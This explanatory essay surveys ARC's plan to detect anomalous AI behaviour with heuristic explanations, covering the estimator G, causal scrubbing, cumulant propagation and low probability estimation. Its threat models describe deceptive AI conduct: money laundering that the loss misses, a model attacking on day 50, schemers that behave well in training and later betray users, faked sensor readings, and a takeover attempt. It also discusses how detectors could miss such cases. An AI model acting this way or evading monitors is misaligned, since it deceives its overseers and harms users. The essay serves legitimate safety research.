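*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm called G, for "guesser". G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs G(Y | Π), a best guess at the value of Y in light of those arguments. Like a program that checks proofs, G does not look for arguments of its own. But it always gives an estimate, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a complete proof.

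In one example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the twenty whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without any arguments, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so G should estimate Y as 20 × 4.5 = 90.

Now we give G a proof that the digit for √101 is 5. G should replace one of the 4.5s with a 5 and keep the others, which gives 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. Once we have given G a proof for every digit, its estimate equals the true sum, 78.

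Someone who treated the same information as a sample, looking only at √101 and assuming that the other digits were similar, would estimate 20 × 5 = 100. In his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says that ARC usually calls a method mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC wants such methods because developers select models that look good on the cases they check, and this good behaviour may not extend to other cases.

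G is useful only if its guesses are reasonable, and ARC has tried to specify what makes them reasonable. One requirement is linearity, which means that G's estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. In symbols, G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π) for any constants a and b. Adding up the twenty separate guesses in the digits example relied on linearity.

G should also respect proofs. If somebody proves that Y is at least 0, we should be able to turn the proof into an argument that keeps G's estimate of Y from being negative, whatever other arguments we add.

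The 2024 paper adds that G should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose we give G no arguments and ask it to estimate what it would output after receiving the proof about √101. The answer should be 90, its present estimate of Y. If it were 92, G should have estimated 92 for Y in the first place. In general, if Π′ is a subset of Π, then G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) should equal G(Y | Π′). The paper calls this property iterated estimation, by analogy with a law of probability theory.

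A related property is error orthogonality, which means that G's estimates of other quantities should not help to predict its error on Y. G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) should be 0 for every X and all subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π. Otherwise we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X, and G should already have done so.

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all the properties they wanted, and their best attempt, cumulant propagation, could give a negative estimate for the average of a square. An algorithm for logic circuits satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates. G could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own output and treating them as a special case, which would not make it any better at estimating.

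### Using G to find anomalies

With such an estimator, one could calculate whether an explanation covers a case. The 2024 paper states the test in terms of the model's loss, a score that is low when the model does well.

Suppose an untrained network has a loss of about 5, and the trained model M averages 0.1 on the trusted set. Without any arguments, G has no information about M's structure, so it should estimate an average loss of about 5. Researchers look for a set of arguments Π that lowers this estimate to close to 0.1. If they find one, Π explains why M does well on the trusted set.

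Then a new input x∗ arrives, and M's loss is again 0.1. The researchers use G to estimate the loss on x∗ from Π alone. If the estimate is close to 0.1, the reasons for M's usual success also explain its success here. If the estimate is 4, M has done well for a reason that Π does not contain, and the test flags x∗.

The paper's example is an AI that manages money. It has a low loss on the trusted set because it makes good financial decisions, but on x∗ because it launders money in a way that the loss function does not detect. An explanation based on good financial decisions would not predict the low loss on x∗.

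This test uses the whole of Π, so it could miss the anomaly if Π also explained why money laundering earns a low loss. The 2022 rule was meant to address this problem. The natural way to combine the two is to also give G smaller sets of arguments that each still explain nearly all of the good performance on the trusted set, and to flag x∗ if G fails to predict its low loss from at least one of the sets.

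One problem with searching for Π is that a true argument can make an estimate worse. In the digits example, the first proof moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, although the correct sum is 78. This was bad luck, but somebody could also mislead G on purpose by giving it only the proofs about √101 and √104. Their digits are 5 and 9, so the estimate would rise to 5 + 9 + 18 × 4.5 = 95.

Researchers who want an explanation of low loss will search for arguments that lower G's estimate, and this search could easily favour misleading ones. Letting two sides argue for high and low estimates does not fix this in general. The 2022 paper constructs an infinite sum with a finite value for which such a debate would drive the estimate to infinity. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising each argument for the computations it contains, so that the search favours short explanations over long lists of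 selected facts. This would not stop a bad argument from distorting G's estimate, but it might help researchers find better ones.

ARC often studies an easier version of the problem, called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted slow model and an untrusted fast one that give similar answers on the trusted set, and researchers find arguments that explain why. On a new input, G uses those arguments and the fast model's internal computation to estimate the slow model's answer without running the slow model. If the estimate differs from the fast model's answer, the fast model may no longer be working as it did on the trusted set. Matolcsi points out that the slow model's answer at least gives this version a clear definition of an anomaly, but he is very pessimistic about finding corresponding parts of the two models.

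### Outliers among the features that matter

Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, describes the plan in plainer terms in a short talk, *Heuristic Arguments* (2023). He starts with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. An advanced AI's internal activations should differ between doing a task and faking it, so one could look for unusual activations.

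Neyman sees two problems with applying a simple outlier detector directly to a model's activations. The detector gives every direction of variation equal importance, although some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It might therefore flag an unusual style of writing, and it might miss a small change in whatever makes the model answer honestly.

The other problem is that an anomaly may lie in a combination of activations. Neyman mentions the product of three activations as a simple example of a feature. Suppose each of the three is either +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on the trusted set. If the four combinations this allows are equally common, each activation is +1 half the time and no two are correlated.

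On x∗ all three are −1, so the product is −1. Each of these values is common on the trusted set, and so is each pair of values. A detector that uses only the averages and the correlations between pairs would give x∗ the same score as a trusted case, but one that uses the product would flag it.

Neyman therefore wants to find the features that causally explain why the model does well on the trusted set, and look for outliers among those. The heuristic argument would supply the features, and researchers would use them to predict the model's reward on x∗. Running the model would show the reward, but not whether the usual features were enough to produce it.

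The 2024 paper ends by suggesting something similar, that an explanation could be a statistical model of the network's activations. Researchers would train this model to account for a particular behaviour. They could start by fitting bell curves to each layer, though the paper describes these as far too simple to explain everything a network does.

### The cost of merging arguments

An explanation of a large network would contain many arguments, and G would have to merge them into one estimate. In the digits example this was easy, because each proof concerned a different digit. Two arguments about a network might overlap, so G should avoid counting the same information twice.

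Christiano and colleagues looked for a rule that would determine how to merge arguments. They required that, across a known distribution of problems, the error of the merged estimate be uncorrelated with each of the estimates that went into it. They call this property accuracy. Unlike iterated estimation, it does not involve G estimating its own output.

They tried it on estimating the average product of n random quantities that jointly follow a bell curve around zero. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. Each term is the product of the pairs' covariances (a covariance measures how much two quantities vary together). Four quantities have three possible pairings, but twenty have more than 650 million. In this setting, an argument is a compact recipe for adding up some of the terms.

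If two arguments produce the partial sums X₁ and X₂, the obvious way to merge them is a weighted sum, β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, with weights that make the result accurate. To find those weights, G needs the number of pairings the two recipes share.

The paper proves that working this out is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast general method for that. The proof turns a logical formula into two recipes that share as many pairings as there are ways to make the formula true, so a fast method for counting the shared pairings would also count those ways.

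This result covers only exact merging by weighted sums, so it does not show that anomaly detection, or even exact merging by other methods, is infeasible. The researchers conjecture that no other fast method would give an accurate merge here. They also give an approximate merging algorithm that is fast unless the arguments overlap too much.

They were discouraged to meet such a barrier in so simple a problem. They also had trouble estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries. If no entry is negative, the permanent cannot be negative, yet the accurate weighted sum sometimes is. They concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right requirement, but they had no replacement that satisfied them. The 2024 paper therefore leaves ARC with a test that depends on G but without a definition of G.

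### Swapping activations

Causal scrubbing is another way to make "explanation" precise. It tests an account of a network's behaviour by experiment. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, where they observe that researchers had done little to measure how well their accounts of a network explained its behaviour.

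*Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about a method it developed, treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations researchers can replace without changing the network's behaviour. To test the claim, they replace those activations with ones the network computed for other inputs. The explanation passes if the behaviour stays the same, but if the behaviour changes, the activations contained something relevant that the explanation left out.

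One of Redwood's examples is a small model that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Suppose someone claims that a certain part of the model only checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. We can test this by replacing that part's activations with its activations on any other string that has the same answer to this check. If the model starts making mistakes, the part must have been doing something else too.

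In a 2022 post, Christiano says that causal scrubbing could replace heuristic arguments in ARC's plan. In the earlier example, an AI checks the date and attacks on day 50. The check gives the same result on every input in the trusted set, so an explanation of the model's good behaviour can allow the activation that stores this result to be swapped between inputs. On day 50, researchers replace it with the activation from day 12, and the model goes back to helping its users. If the explanation still applied, the swap would have made no difference, so they flag the case.

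Researchers can run this version on existing networks without first working out how to define G. But it can also lead them to accept a bad explanation. Suppose one part of a network raises its score by five points and another lowers it by five. An explanation that ignores both parts may predict the overall score perfectly, even though it omits two important mechanisms. The method also judges explanations by their results on samples, so it does not meet ARC's standard of never assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Christiano expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties overall.

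A more recent method does not need an explicit explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which measure how much two samples depend on the same model parameters, to test how far the trusted samples account for a new output. If the output has little connection to the trusted samples, the method treats that as a sign that a different mechanism produced it.

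## Can such explanations be found for real networks?

Every version of ARC's test requires an explanation of the network, and nobody has one for a network of practical size. In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director to look for a way to produce such explanations. He writes in *returning to arc* that the plan rests mainly on two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and the other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity.

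The belief that such explanations exist is based on past experience in mathematics and physics. Simulated billiard balls may unexpectedly gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to succeed 1 per cent of the time may succeed 99 per cent of the time. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to agree roughly with the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Neural networks are also computations, though far larger ones, so Christiano thinks it very likely that even GPT-5.6 has an explanation of this kind.

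The Hadamard conjecture is one awkward case for the principle. It states that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, reports that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but that ARC could not find a simple argument for it. If the principle is right, either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it to be true.

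The bet that such explanations can be found with a practical amount of computation is much riskier. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, produces behaviours far more complex than anything mathematicians have explained by hand. ARC hopes to find the explanations by gradient descent as well. Christiano thinks the chance that this is tractable is less than 50%.

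He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that no feasible amount of testing could settle. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi recalls colleagues at ARC giving the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance, but he puts it at roughly zero.

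### Competing with sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC now uses sampling as the standard to beat. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. For networks with random weights, the method should need only the weights. For a trained network, it may also need "advice", meaning information about the structure that training created.

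Beating sampling is a more concrete goal than defining G, because anyone can measure whether a method has succeeded. Neyman and colleagues attribute most of ARC's progress in 2025 to this goal.

Winer's post for the Alignment Research Center uses an example from number theory to show what "mechanistic" rules out. The problem is to find how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Each number gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and S is the average score.

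Suppose we check 1,000 numbers at random and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. We then estimate S as 40/1,000, or 0.04, assuming that the numbers we did not check resemble the ones we did.

A mechanistic method can start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. Its estimate of S is then 0 before we check any numbers. Checking 1,000 numbers replaces their guessed scores with known ones and leaves the other guesses at 0. The new estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

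If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the true value of S is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. So the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate here. The Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026, implies that S is roughly as small as the coin-flip reasoning predicts.

A mechanistic method may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it does not assume that the rest are similar. Its estimate can be badly wrong if its starting presumptions are false. ARC holds that whenever they are false, there is an argument that would correct the estimate if given to the method as advice.

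### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed mechanistic method is an improved version of cumulant propagation, which it first proposed in 2022. It applies to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer of an MLP takes a list of numbers, calculates weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

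Cumulant propagation follows a summary of all possible inputs through the network, rather than a single input. The summary consists of cumulants, which describe the shape of a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all 0 for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

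Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, choose a maximum order K and proceed as follows:

1. Start with the inputs. These are independent and follow a standard bell curve, so every average is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Use the layer's weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no new error.
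3. Estimate how ReLU changes the cumulants, using a series of polynomials to approximate the function. Keep the results up to order K and drop nearly everything above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then read off the averages at the output.

A tiny network shows what each order contributes. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons in the first layer, which calculate ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). A neuron in the second layer adds the first two values, subtracts the other two and applies ReLU to the result. We want this neuron's average output, which is 0.330.

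Each first-layer neuron has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If we treat the four neurons as unrelated, the sum that enters the last neuron has an average of 0 and a variance of 4 × 0.341 = 1.364. For a bell curve with that average and variance, the average after ReLU is 0.466, which is much too high.

The mistake is treating ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) as unrelated. Whenever one is positive the other is 0, so their covariance is −0.159. The two neurons that depend on x₂ have the same covariance. Including these covariances lowers the variance of the sum to 0.727 and the estimate to 0.340. The remaining error comes from treating the sum's distribution as a bell curve. The sum's fourth-order cumulant is about 0.23, while a bell curve's is 0, and correcting for that gives an estimate of 0.334.

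Higher-order cumulants take a lot of computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order and 4 billion fourth-order, although many are duplicates. Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store the highest-order cumulants when K is 3 or more, which reduces the running time by a factor roughly equal to the width of the network.

They also had to treat each neuron's variance separately. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically small, so a short series gives a good approximation. A neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, and a short series can be very inaccurate for it. When the researchers removed their corrections for this and for part of the next order up, the error stopped falling with width.

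### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights. They divided the mean squared error of the estimates by the variance of a single run, so sampling with N inputs scores 1/N. To get the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs.

In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the best versions of the method to reach the same error. With four hidden layers, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

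The researchers also proved that for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The advantage in running time is then proportional to the width. The proof assumes that the network applies polynomials instead of ReLU, but the researchers believe it can be extended.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, although the researchers expect better programming to fix this.

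This is strong evidence for the matching sampling principle in one setting. But the networks are untrained, with random weights, and their inputs come from a distribution with a simple formula. When the researchers used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes weights less random.

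Depth is also a problem even if the weights stay random. ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 to find better methods. Entrants receive the weights of random MLPs and have to estimate the average output of each neuron within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but the organisers say in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expect the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

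That has not happened so far. The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. A participant, jamesrahenry (2026), reviewed the entrants' published methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. One team's improved version of cumulant propagation had an error 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order version, but still about eight times that of a sampling method that used a carefully spaced set of inputs. The same team also reduced the error of a sampling estimate by about 18 per cent by correcting it with a calculation from the weights of the first nine layers.

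The results do not refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist, but nobody has found one for deep networks, even with random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in Phase 1. AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's. They have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, a ratio of 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where cumulant propagation beat sampling. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners are due to be announced on 15 November.

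### Small trained networks

Trained networks are harder to explain, even tiny ones. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers, trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network ARC discusses in detail has 10 parameters and has to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers whose values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. ARC used this to calculate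 an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

ARC also uses a test called surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation is complete. The test adds up how much coincidence the explanation relies on, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing on the side you named. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add about 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network, and thinks that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

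The same approach more or less works for a network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input. It fails for one with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and checking them one by one would take too long. ARC instead worked out what 5 of the network's 16 neurons do. One of them keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. ARC used what it learned to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate.

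But the handmade network does not explain the trained one. ARC does not know what most of the other 11 neurons do, and cannot calculate the 95.3 per cent figure from the weights as efficiently as it can estimate it by sampling. Christiano wrote in a comment under his 2026 post that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. Large language models have billions of parameters, so an explanation-finder would have to improve enormously to be useful in a detector.

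Other groups are putting less effort into complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could make a more direct difference. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

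### Estimating rare failures

ARC would use a good estimator mainly for low probability estimation, which requires a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise definition of catastrophe. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that even a catastrophe too rare to appear in testing matters, because a change in the inputs could make it much more likely later.

Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but an intelligent model might notice an inconsistency and realise it is being tested. With low probability estimation, testers could randomise the president's name and other details instead of having to write a convincing fake. A few of the possible newspapers would then be convincing. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves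 only if all three are active. An estimator that used this structure could give the probability of misbehaviour without anyone finding a newspaper that triggers it. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

This requires a catastrophe detector, a program that decides whether an output is catastrophic. Neyman and colleagues suggest building one from several copies of GPT-5 that investigate the output carefully. It would not matter if the detector were far too slow to check everything the model does after deployment, because developers would need it only to define what the estimator estimates.

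So far the results depend heavily on the kind of network. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of a random network with four hidden layers would exceed a threshold. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Its typical error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, where sampling did worse than guessing zero.

Hilton and his colleagues tried to estimate how often the top prediction of small trained language models would be a particular unlikely word. Their best method based on the models' internals beat plain sampling. But importance sampling, which tests inputs chosen to make the rare event more likely and then corrects for that choice, worked better still.

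Low probability estimation requires a definition of catastrophe and produces a probability, usually for a whole distribution of inputs. MAD instead uses a trusted set to judge a single output, without requiring a definition of a bad output.

The two would overlap if an estimator also worked on individual cases. In his comments under *returning to arc*, Christiano imagines using it to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimator would never identify a takeover attempt as such, but he expects the probability to jump when the model started trying to take over.

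The question covers only what an investigation would find. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica that nobody can tell from the original, the correct answer is that an investigation would probably find nothing wrong, but MAD is still meant to flag this case. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and held a major investigation at the most damning moment. He thinks an estimator that could answer this question would provide most of what ARC wants, though it would still be "far from bulletproof".

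Matolcsi doubts that the estimates can be good enough even for visible catastrophes. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he describes a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Any list of test inputs written in advance would almost certainly omit the factors. Even a perfect estimator would give a probability of catastrophe so small that training to reduce it would have no noticeable effect. Hilton hopes researchers could describe the inputs indirectly, for example as all inputs for which a certain calculation gives a certain result, without being able to produce one. No existing estimator can do this for a trained model.

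### Brute facts

Another of Matolcsi's examples raises a more general problem. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 messages. If the three are independent, they occur together in about 8 messages in a trillion. But people who write unkind messages may also be more likely to write untrue ones, which would make the combination far more common. This correlation comes from how people behave, and the model's weights may contain no information about it.

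Language models also contain many memorised facts. Given the word "Barack", OpenAI's early model GPT-2 will probably continue with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network. Matolcsi argues that an explanation of the network has to accept some such facts without explaining them, and that it is unclear which ones. If "Obama follows Barack" needs no explanation, somebody could say the same of "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and the explanation would then leave out any deceptive motive behind the good behaviour.

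An explanation-finder that accepts too little has the opposite problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that looks for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model does not use, and exhaust its limited computing budget before finding the motive that matters. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search towards the right facts.

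Xu replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general, yet gradient descent separates them well enough. He hopes a suitable score for explanations would do the same. A deceptive model works out how to behave from its aims, so its good behaviour would not count as a memorised fact.

Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent reinforces whatever improves the model's performance and does not reliably remove scheming. A search for explanations would have to uncover the scheming even if including it made the explanation no simpler and no better at predicting performance, and would have to leave out countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

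Hilton at first considered the problem less important. He thought that a formal theory of explanations that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something even if ARC's larger plan failed. After further discussion he accepted that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the question of brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. But he expected the question to become clearer once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

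Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its plan. When Matolcsi was there, ARC expected to accept some facts about a network's calculations without explanation, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything that happens inside a computation, leaving only facts about where the inputs come from unexplained. For example, if losing its queen makes a program 96 per cent less likely to win against a given opponent, an estimator should be able to derive that figure from the two programs and the rules of chess.

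Christiano imagines a single explanation, about as long as the network's list of weights, that records all the structure training has put into the network. This would remove the need to decide which parts of a network deserve an explanation. An estimator would use the explanation to answer many questions, and would calculate the unstructured details when needed.

ARC would prefer the simplest set of facts about the inputs from which it could derive the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up only a tiny part of the network. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because it depends on everything the model does. Christiano therefore expects that a search for simple facts would rule out the claim about good behaviour as a brute fact, and that ARC would have to explain that behaviour through the mechanism that produces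 it.

Winer gives a reason for treating the two kinds of fact differently. Nobody can calculate from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so somebody has to measure it. He thinks this is safe because nothing has selected the public's habits to look good to people or to fool them, whereas training has selected the model's weights to look good and possibly to fool.

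Christiano's reply gives a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but it makes the task larger, because ARC would have to explain all the structure in a large model when it cannot yet do so for one with 432 parameters. Some of Matolcsi's problem remains, since ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to learn. Christiano hopes that learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training score will cover everything the model could have learned. ARC has done little work on this, and he expects that if the plan fails, it will probably also fail on networks whose inputs come from a known formula.

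### MAD on the back burner

An estimator that met all of ARC's goals could predict that a model will do well on an input, but MAD also requires determining whether the model does well for the usual reasons. Christiano believes explanations would help with this, because developers could then define a training objective by what causes their observations instead of by the observations themselves. ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

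ARC is giving MAD low priority while its researchers try to understand why models perform well in the first place. Winer points out in his ARC post that MAD has neither a well-defined conjecture to test nor serious evidence behind it. Researchers can at least test the matching sampling principle on one kind of network after another.

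## Can a detector tell a new good action from a new bad one?

If ARC learned to explain large networks, a detector built on those explanations could report that a model had produced an output by a new mechanism, but this would not tell its users whether the output was harmful. The detector would miss harm done by a mechanism that was already at work on the trusted set, and it would raise a false alarm if the model did something useful by a new mechanism.

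### The planner and the calendar

The AI that attacks on day 50 seems to do harm through a mechanism it was already using, but Xu replied to Filan that a detector would notice when the AI's date check first gave a different result.

Christiano gave a version of this reply that does not involve dates. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might be one cause of a model's good behaviour in training. The explanation of that behaviour would then include the deception, and might also cover a later betrayal.

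In reply, Christiano imagined a model that decides before every answer whether to tell the truth or betray its users. On the trusted set it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation, which keeps only some parts of the full explanation, can therefore replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the model's behaviour there. When the model later lies, this sub-explanation does not account for the lie. The test flags the lie even though the full explanation covers it, because the test needs only one sub-explanation that covers the trusted set and fails on the new case.

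But the same rule flags any constant that changes, so it also flags the new year when a harmless model receives its first request from 2024. Filan said this problem "seeps into a bunch of stuff" and mentioned Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023. No user had said anything like that in training.

A new year also affects many requests at once. If a model answers a million requests a day and a tenth of them depend on the date, the detector could raise 100,000 alarms on 1 January, all with the same cause. Inspectors could whitelist the new year, but only narrowly. The new year changes the date a harmless model puts at the top of a letter, but in a model that plans to attack in 2024, it also changes the decision to behave well. The detector can still catch that changed decision if the inspectors whitelist only the new date, but not if they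 whitelist everything that changes with it.

A harmless model will also have many such changes. It will calculate different ages for people and apply different tax rules. Somebody has to separate these from the change that matters, but the rule provides no way to do so.

### A schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi, whose posts ARC recommends for understanding the objections to its plans, doubts there is a good place to draw the line. He argues that if we describe reasons broadly, a schemer betrays its users for the same reason it behaved well in training: it does whatever most helps it gain power in the long term. A narrower description may cause many false alarms. He accepts that a suitable line may exist, but never understood why ARC believes it must. The problem is worse if the schemer was already doing small, unnoticed harm in the trusted set.

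Christiano's sub-explanations partly answer this question. "The model does whatever helps it gain power" explains both the good behaviour and the betrayal, while "the model answers honestly" explains only the good behaviour. The test uses whichever sub-explanation accounts for the least of the new case, so the broad one doesn't stop it from flagging the betrayal.

This makes the test strict, so it does not reduce false alarms. Imagine an honest medical assistant that has always correctly concluded that it did not need to call an ambulance. A sub-explanation can treat that conclusion as a constant. The first time a patient has a heart attack and the assistant calls for help, the test flags the call for the same reason it would flag a betrayal.

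Ramana Kumar, another commenter, described a different way harm could go undetected. An explanation of a network describes its circuits, which may not correspond to human concepts. Some group of circuits might match the concept of object permanence on the trusted set but treat a substitute as the original diamond in some unfamiliar situation. The usual explanation would then still account for the model's prediction, even though the diamond was gone.

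Christiano replied that he was willing to assume the model was as strange as possible, but he wanted to know what would be happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuits would handle both that event and the ordinary case. He could not find an example and tentatively thought that none exists. It is hard to go further without a definition of "explanation".

Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and Kumar thought ARC had in effect defined knowledge so that this could not happen. Christiano disagreed, because researchers could look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors when no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from the normal reason for the sensor readings. Once they had a working method, they could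 also test it on backdoors and real cases of tampering. Both would be fair tests of the idea.

### Three ways for a diamond to appear safe

To show how a detector might flag a good action, the Alignment Research Center post uses a small diagram of causes. The vault now has a pressure plate under the diamond as well as a camera. Both can look undisturbed in three ways:

| What happens | Where the diamond is | Why both sensors look normal |
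|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | In the vault | They respond to the diamond |
| A clever defence stops a thief | In the vault | They respond to the diamond |
| A thief takes it and fakes the readings | Gone | The thief has tampered with each one |

In the diagram, the quiet day and the clever defence both lead to "the diamond is safe", which leads to the two sensor readings. Tampering leads to the readings directly.

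Christiano believed that ARC's basic test could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence. But if the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the test might also distinguish the defence from the trusted data. It may then flag the defence as readily as the tampering, even if the AI has an accurate model of how to stop a thief.

Matolcsi gives a more extreme example. Suppose no case in the trusted set involved nanobots. A robber builds a swarm of them to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's nanobots before they leave the vault. The diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary around the usual reasons for the diamond staying in the vault would include this case and still exclude sensor tampering as anomalous.

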